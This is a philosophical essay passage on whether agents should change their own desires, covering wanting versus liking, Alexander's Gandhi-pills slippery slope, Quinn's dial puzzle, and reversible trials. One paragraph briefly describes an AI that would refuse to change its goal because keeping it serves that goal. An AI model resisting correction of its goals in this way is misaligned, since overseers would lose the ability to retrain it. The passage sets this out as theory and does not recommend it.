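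Yudkowsky finds it horrifying that Peer altered himself to enjoy carving table legs. He objects that Peer learns nothing from the latest leg that he had not learned from the others, and might as well have altered himself to enjoy noughts and crosses. One reader replied that solving yet another irrelevant mathematical problem seemed no better than carving yet another table leg. Peer would presumably agree now that he no longer cares about mathematics, but he could have objected to the change when he still did.

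*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that an AI that keeps making false predictions has a reason to correct them, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. But an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall has no reason to change that goal, because it will see that keeping it leads to more such cheesecakes. An agent that cares about enjoyment but wants what it doesn't enjoy is more like the AI with false predictions because, unlike Peer, it can find the fault by its own standards.

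But noticing a fault is not enough to correct it. The woman with the thalamic electrode knew something was wrong but kept using the electrode. A decoupled change can therefore also last a long time, and the agent is worse off while it lasts. The argument shows that people are less likely to reverse coupled changes, but it doesn't show that those changes are bad for them.

How far a change displaces an agent's other goals matters more than whether the agent would complain about it afterwards. Someone who has learned to enjoy coffee, for example, is content and has no wish to go back, but she has lost very little, because her friendships, work and politics are the same as before.

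Love is harder to explain in this way, because it can displace much of what a person wanted before. A woman who planned to work abroad might fall in love, stay at home and never regret it. If lasting contentment with a changed life were a reason to refuse the change, she should have avoided falling in love, which few people would accept. She could say that the relationship serves her earlier desire for companionship, but the same argument would justify a potion that made her love the first person she saw.

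If she found out that the man had been lying to her for years, ordinary love would probably weaken, while the potion might keep her devoted to him. Peer's enthusiasm for table legs likewise does not seem to depend on anything he might discover about them. So it is useful to ask of a coupled change whether the new desire would fade if its object proved worse than the agent had thought.

It is also better to ask this before the change than after. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes observes that people are often glad their desires have changed over the decades and think they have grown wiser. He adds that a cynic would say they have painted the target around the arrow. A person's approval of a change in herself is weak evidence that the change was good if it would have made her approve either way.

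### Wanting less and enjoying more

A person who wanted less and enjoyed more might be content, or might stop doing anything. Byrnes imagines a man who is making steady progress in a long campaign for nuclear disarmament. Someone offers him a psychedelic drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. He refuses because he wants the campaign to succeed and would stop working on it if he accepted.

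His refusal is reasonable because his goal is about the world, not how he feels, and contentment would not remove any weapons. A retired person with no unfinished project would give up much less by accepting the same offer. The campaigner might accept once the weapons were gone, or accept a smaller dose if he were about to quit from exhaustion.

Even someone who cares only about pleasure needs some wanting. Suppose a woman wants and likes a concert at 6 and sitting at home at 1, and getting to the concert takes 2 units of effort. She goes, because 6 − 2 is more than 1. A treatment then lowers her wanting for the concert to 2 but raises her liking for it to 9. She also comes to like sitting at home at 3, though she still wants it at 1. She now stays home, because 2 − 2 is less than 1. She gets 3 units of pleasure, down from 6, or from 4 after subtracting the effort. If someone had helped her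 get to the concert, she would have got 9 from it.

The rats that stopped eating after losing their dopamine were in a similar position and survived only because someone fed them. An agent should therefore accept this kind of change only if it will still want things enough to get them, or if someone else will reliably provide them.

### Verdicts for each kind of change

| Wanting | Liking | Usual verdict | Exception |
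|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Accept | It would crowd out goals the agent cares about more |
| Down | Down | Refuse | The agent would rather give the thing up |
| Up | Down | Refuse | The thing is valuable enough to make up for the lost pleasure |
| Down | Up | Accept with care | An important project depends on the agent's drive |
| Up | Same | Refuse | The agent wanted the thing less than it was worth |
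| Down | Same | Accept for a craving | The agent already wanted the thing too little |
| Same | Up | Accept | Wanting is likely to rise later and crowd out other goals |
| Same | Down | Refuse | The loss of pleasure protects against a relapse |
| Up a lot | Up a little | Refuse | The agent would still choose its best option |

People who seek treatment for drinking already act on one of these verdicts when they ask for less craving. A rise in liking alone may also increase wanting, though it looks like the easiest change to accept because it improves what the agent already does. In Byrnes's account, the brain has one learning process that updates beliefs about the world and another that updates desires. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda learns a fact without any change in desires, but someone who finds a new activity very pleasant will want to do it again. An agent that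 accepts more pleasure from scrolling may eventually want to scroll more, so it should judge the offer as a change to both liking and wanting.

### Gandhi and the pills

An agent might refuse a large change but accept it in small pieces. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, another essay by Alexander, illustrates this with a story about Gandhi. Gandhi would refuse $1 million to take a pill that turned him into a murderer, because he doesn't want people to die. But he would accept the same offer for a pill that reduced his reluctance to murder by only 1%, because he would still be almost completely peaceful and could give the million to charity.

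Gandhi then gets the same offer repeatedly. At the start he might think it safe to take five pills and stop at 95% of his original reluctance. But at 95%, when he decides about the sixth pill, he cares slightly less about pacifism and would be comfortable at 90%. At 90% he would be comfortable at 85%. If this continues, he ends up with $100 million and no reluctance to kill anyone.

Alexander suggests that Gandhi take five pills and commit in advance to stopping there. Gandhi could swear an oath, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Refusing even the first pill seems too cautious, because one pill would hardly change how he behaves.

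The penalty has to be large enough to deter the later Gandhi. Suppose the possessions are worth $3 million to him. After five pills he could take five more, collect $5 million, lose the possessions and still be $2 million better off. It would be safer for the friend to lock up the remaining pills, because then the limit would not depend on what the later Gandhi wants.

The slide also depends on each Gandhi failing to predict what the next one will do. Suppose each Gandhi will accept a loss of at most five percentage points from his current level of reluctance, and knows that later Gandhis will reason the same way. From 5% or below, he will go to zero. At 6%, he sees that one more pill would take him to 5% and then to zero, a loss of six points, so he stops. At 11%, he can go down to 6%, but at 12% one more pill would eventually take him to 6%, again a loss of six points, so he stops there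 too. By the same reasoning, he stops at every multiple of six. The original Gandhi therefore takes four pills, stops at 96% and keeps $4 million.

This Gandhi reasons like the realistic agent in the formal models. But a small error in predicting his later selves would change the result. If the Gandhi at 96% turned out to accept a loss of six points, he would go on to 90%. Someone who can't predict his later selves this precisely still needs a limit that those selves can't move.

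Small steps can also mislead a person whose desires stay the same. In a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man wears a device with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can advance it by one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to advance. Yet at the highest settings he would be in agony and would gladly return all the money to be rid of the device.

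White (2017) thinks it is fairly clear that the man should advance at least a few times and stop before the pain gets too bad. It is harder to explain why he should stop at any particular setting, since he would always prefer the next one. Quinn says he should choose an acceptable stopping point and keep to it. White appeals instead to reasoning about a hypothetical plan. Either way, the man has to think about the whole series of steps, as Gandhi does when he fixes a limit. Comparing each new step with the starting point would also help both him and Gandhi.

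A limit is easier to keep when it stands out from the alternatives. Alexander describes playing a computer game late in the evening with work the next day. At midnight he tells himself that ten more minutes won't matter, and at 12:10 he can say the same thing. If he has already settled on midnight, he can regard one more turn as giving up the only limit he is likely to respect. Midnight stands out more than 12:10, and for Gandhi, "no pills" stands out much more than "five pills". So if Gandhi has no friend to lock up the rest of the pills, refusing the first one may be wise after all.

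### Whether approval would decide

Someone who could edit her own desires might approve of one change and crave another. Alexander argues that her approval would usually win. In his view, approval rewards an action only slightly, while effort discourages it. A man who approves of learning Swahili may never study, because studying is hard work. But telling his friends that he is going to learn it takes almost no effort, so approval is enough to make him do that.

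People use such easy actions to control harder ones. A dieter doesn't buy sweets, because he knows he would eat them at home. A woman who overspends freezes her credit cards in a block of ice. Alexander expects that if people could reprogram themselves by pressing a button, approval would decide whether they pressed it, since pressing would take no effort and they would never have been rewarded for it.

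This is plausible for the first press. But if the change itself feels good or creates an urge, the person has a reason other than approval to press again, as patient B-19 did when he stimulated his own brain. Low effort also makes it easier to act on a craving. The dieter and the woman with the frozen cards both succeed by making it harder to do what they crave. With a single button for every change, someone who removed her craving for alcohol on a calm morning could just as easily restore it on a bad night.

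It is also unclear whether an agent's approval of a desire should decide if it keeps that desire. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes traces pride and self-image to the reward people get from thinking that those they admire approve of them. A child might be proud of knowing a great deal about Disney princesses because the older children at school are interested in them, or because she loves the films. Her approval would be the same in both cases, but in the first it would depend on what others think. If she could edit her desires, she might remove a harmless pleasure just because it embarrassed her.

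A reasonable compromise is for her to refuse changes she disapproves of, without requiring herself to approve of every pleasure she has. She would not give herself a desire she disapproves of, but before removing one she already has, she would ask whether it does any harm and how much she would miss it. It would also help if pressing the button took no effort but the change happened a week later, and she could cancel it at any time before then. She could then easily start a change she approves of, but a brief craving would not last long enough to complete one.

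### Trials and ways back

When an agent is unsure about a change, it can gain a lot from being able to undo it. Suppose a woman is considering a change that, judged by the desires she had before it, has a 60% chance of making each week 3 units better and a 40% chance of making each week 4 units worse. Over 50 weeks, a permanent change has an expected value of 0.6 × 150 − 0.4 × 200 = 10 units. If she can undo it after two bad weeks, the expected value rises to 0.6 × 150 − 0.4 × 8 = 86.8 units.

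But she has to want to undo it. If the bad outcome also leaves her content, she will keep it, and the value falls back to 10. An ordinary trial period therefore works well for a decoupled rise in wanting, as long as the urge does not stop her from ending the trial. It works badly for a coupled change, because she will judge the trial by her new desires.

A better trial would end automatically after two weeks, restoring her old desires before she decided whether to make the change permanent. She would remember what the new life was like but judge it by her old desires. Someone offered Peer's enthusiasm for table legs could try it this way at little risk.

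Trying a change first works only if the trial leaves no lasting trace. Byrnes has never smoked a cigarette because he doesn't want to become addicted, which he calls "deliberate incomplete exploration". Even a short trial might create the desire he wants to avoid. Evidence that sensitization lasts in rats supports his caution. With changes like this, it is better to learn from other people's experience, including people who stopped, since those who continued may be content only because of the change.

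The simpler rule of refusing every change to oneself would exclude useful changes. Everitt and colleagues point out that penalizing an artificial agent for any self-modification would also discourage it from adopting a faster program that behaves in much the same way. They describe another design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", which rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. A person can't prove this about falling in love or taking a drug, so she has to rely on limits, delays and trials that end by themselves.
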